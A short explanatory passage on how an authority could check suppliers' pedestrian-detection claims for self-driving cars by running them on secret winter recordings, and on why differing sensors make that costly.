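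Authorities could combine the two approaches by testing claims on data the maker has never seen. The snowy city's authority, for example, could record a few thousand pedestrians over several winters, keep the recordings secret and run every supplier's detector on them. A supplier could not train for this test, and the recordings would not share the gaps in its own data. But cameras and laser scanners differ between cars, so the authority might have to record with each maker's sensors, and few authorities have the staff or money to do that.
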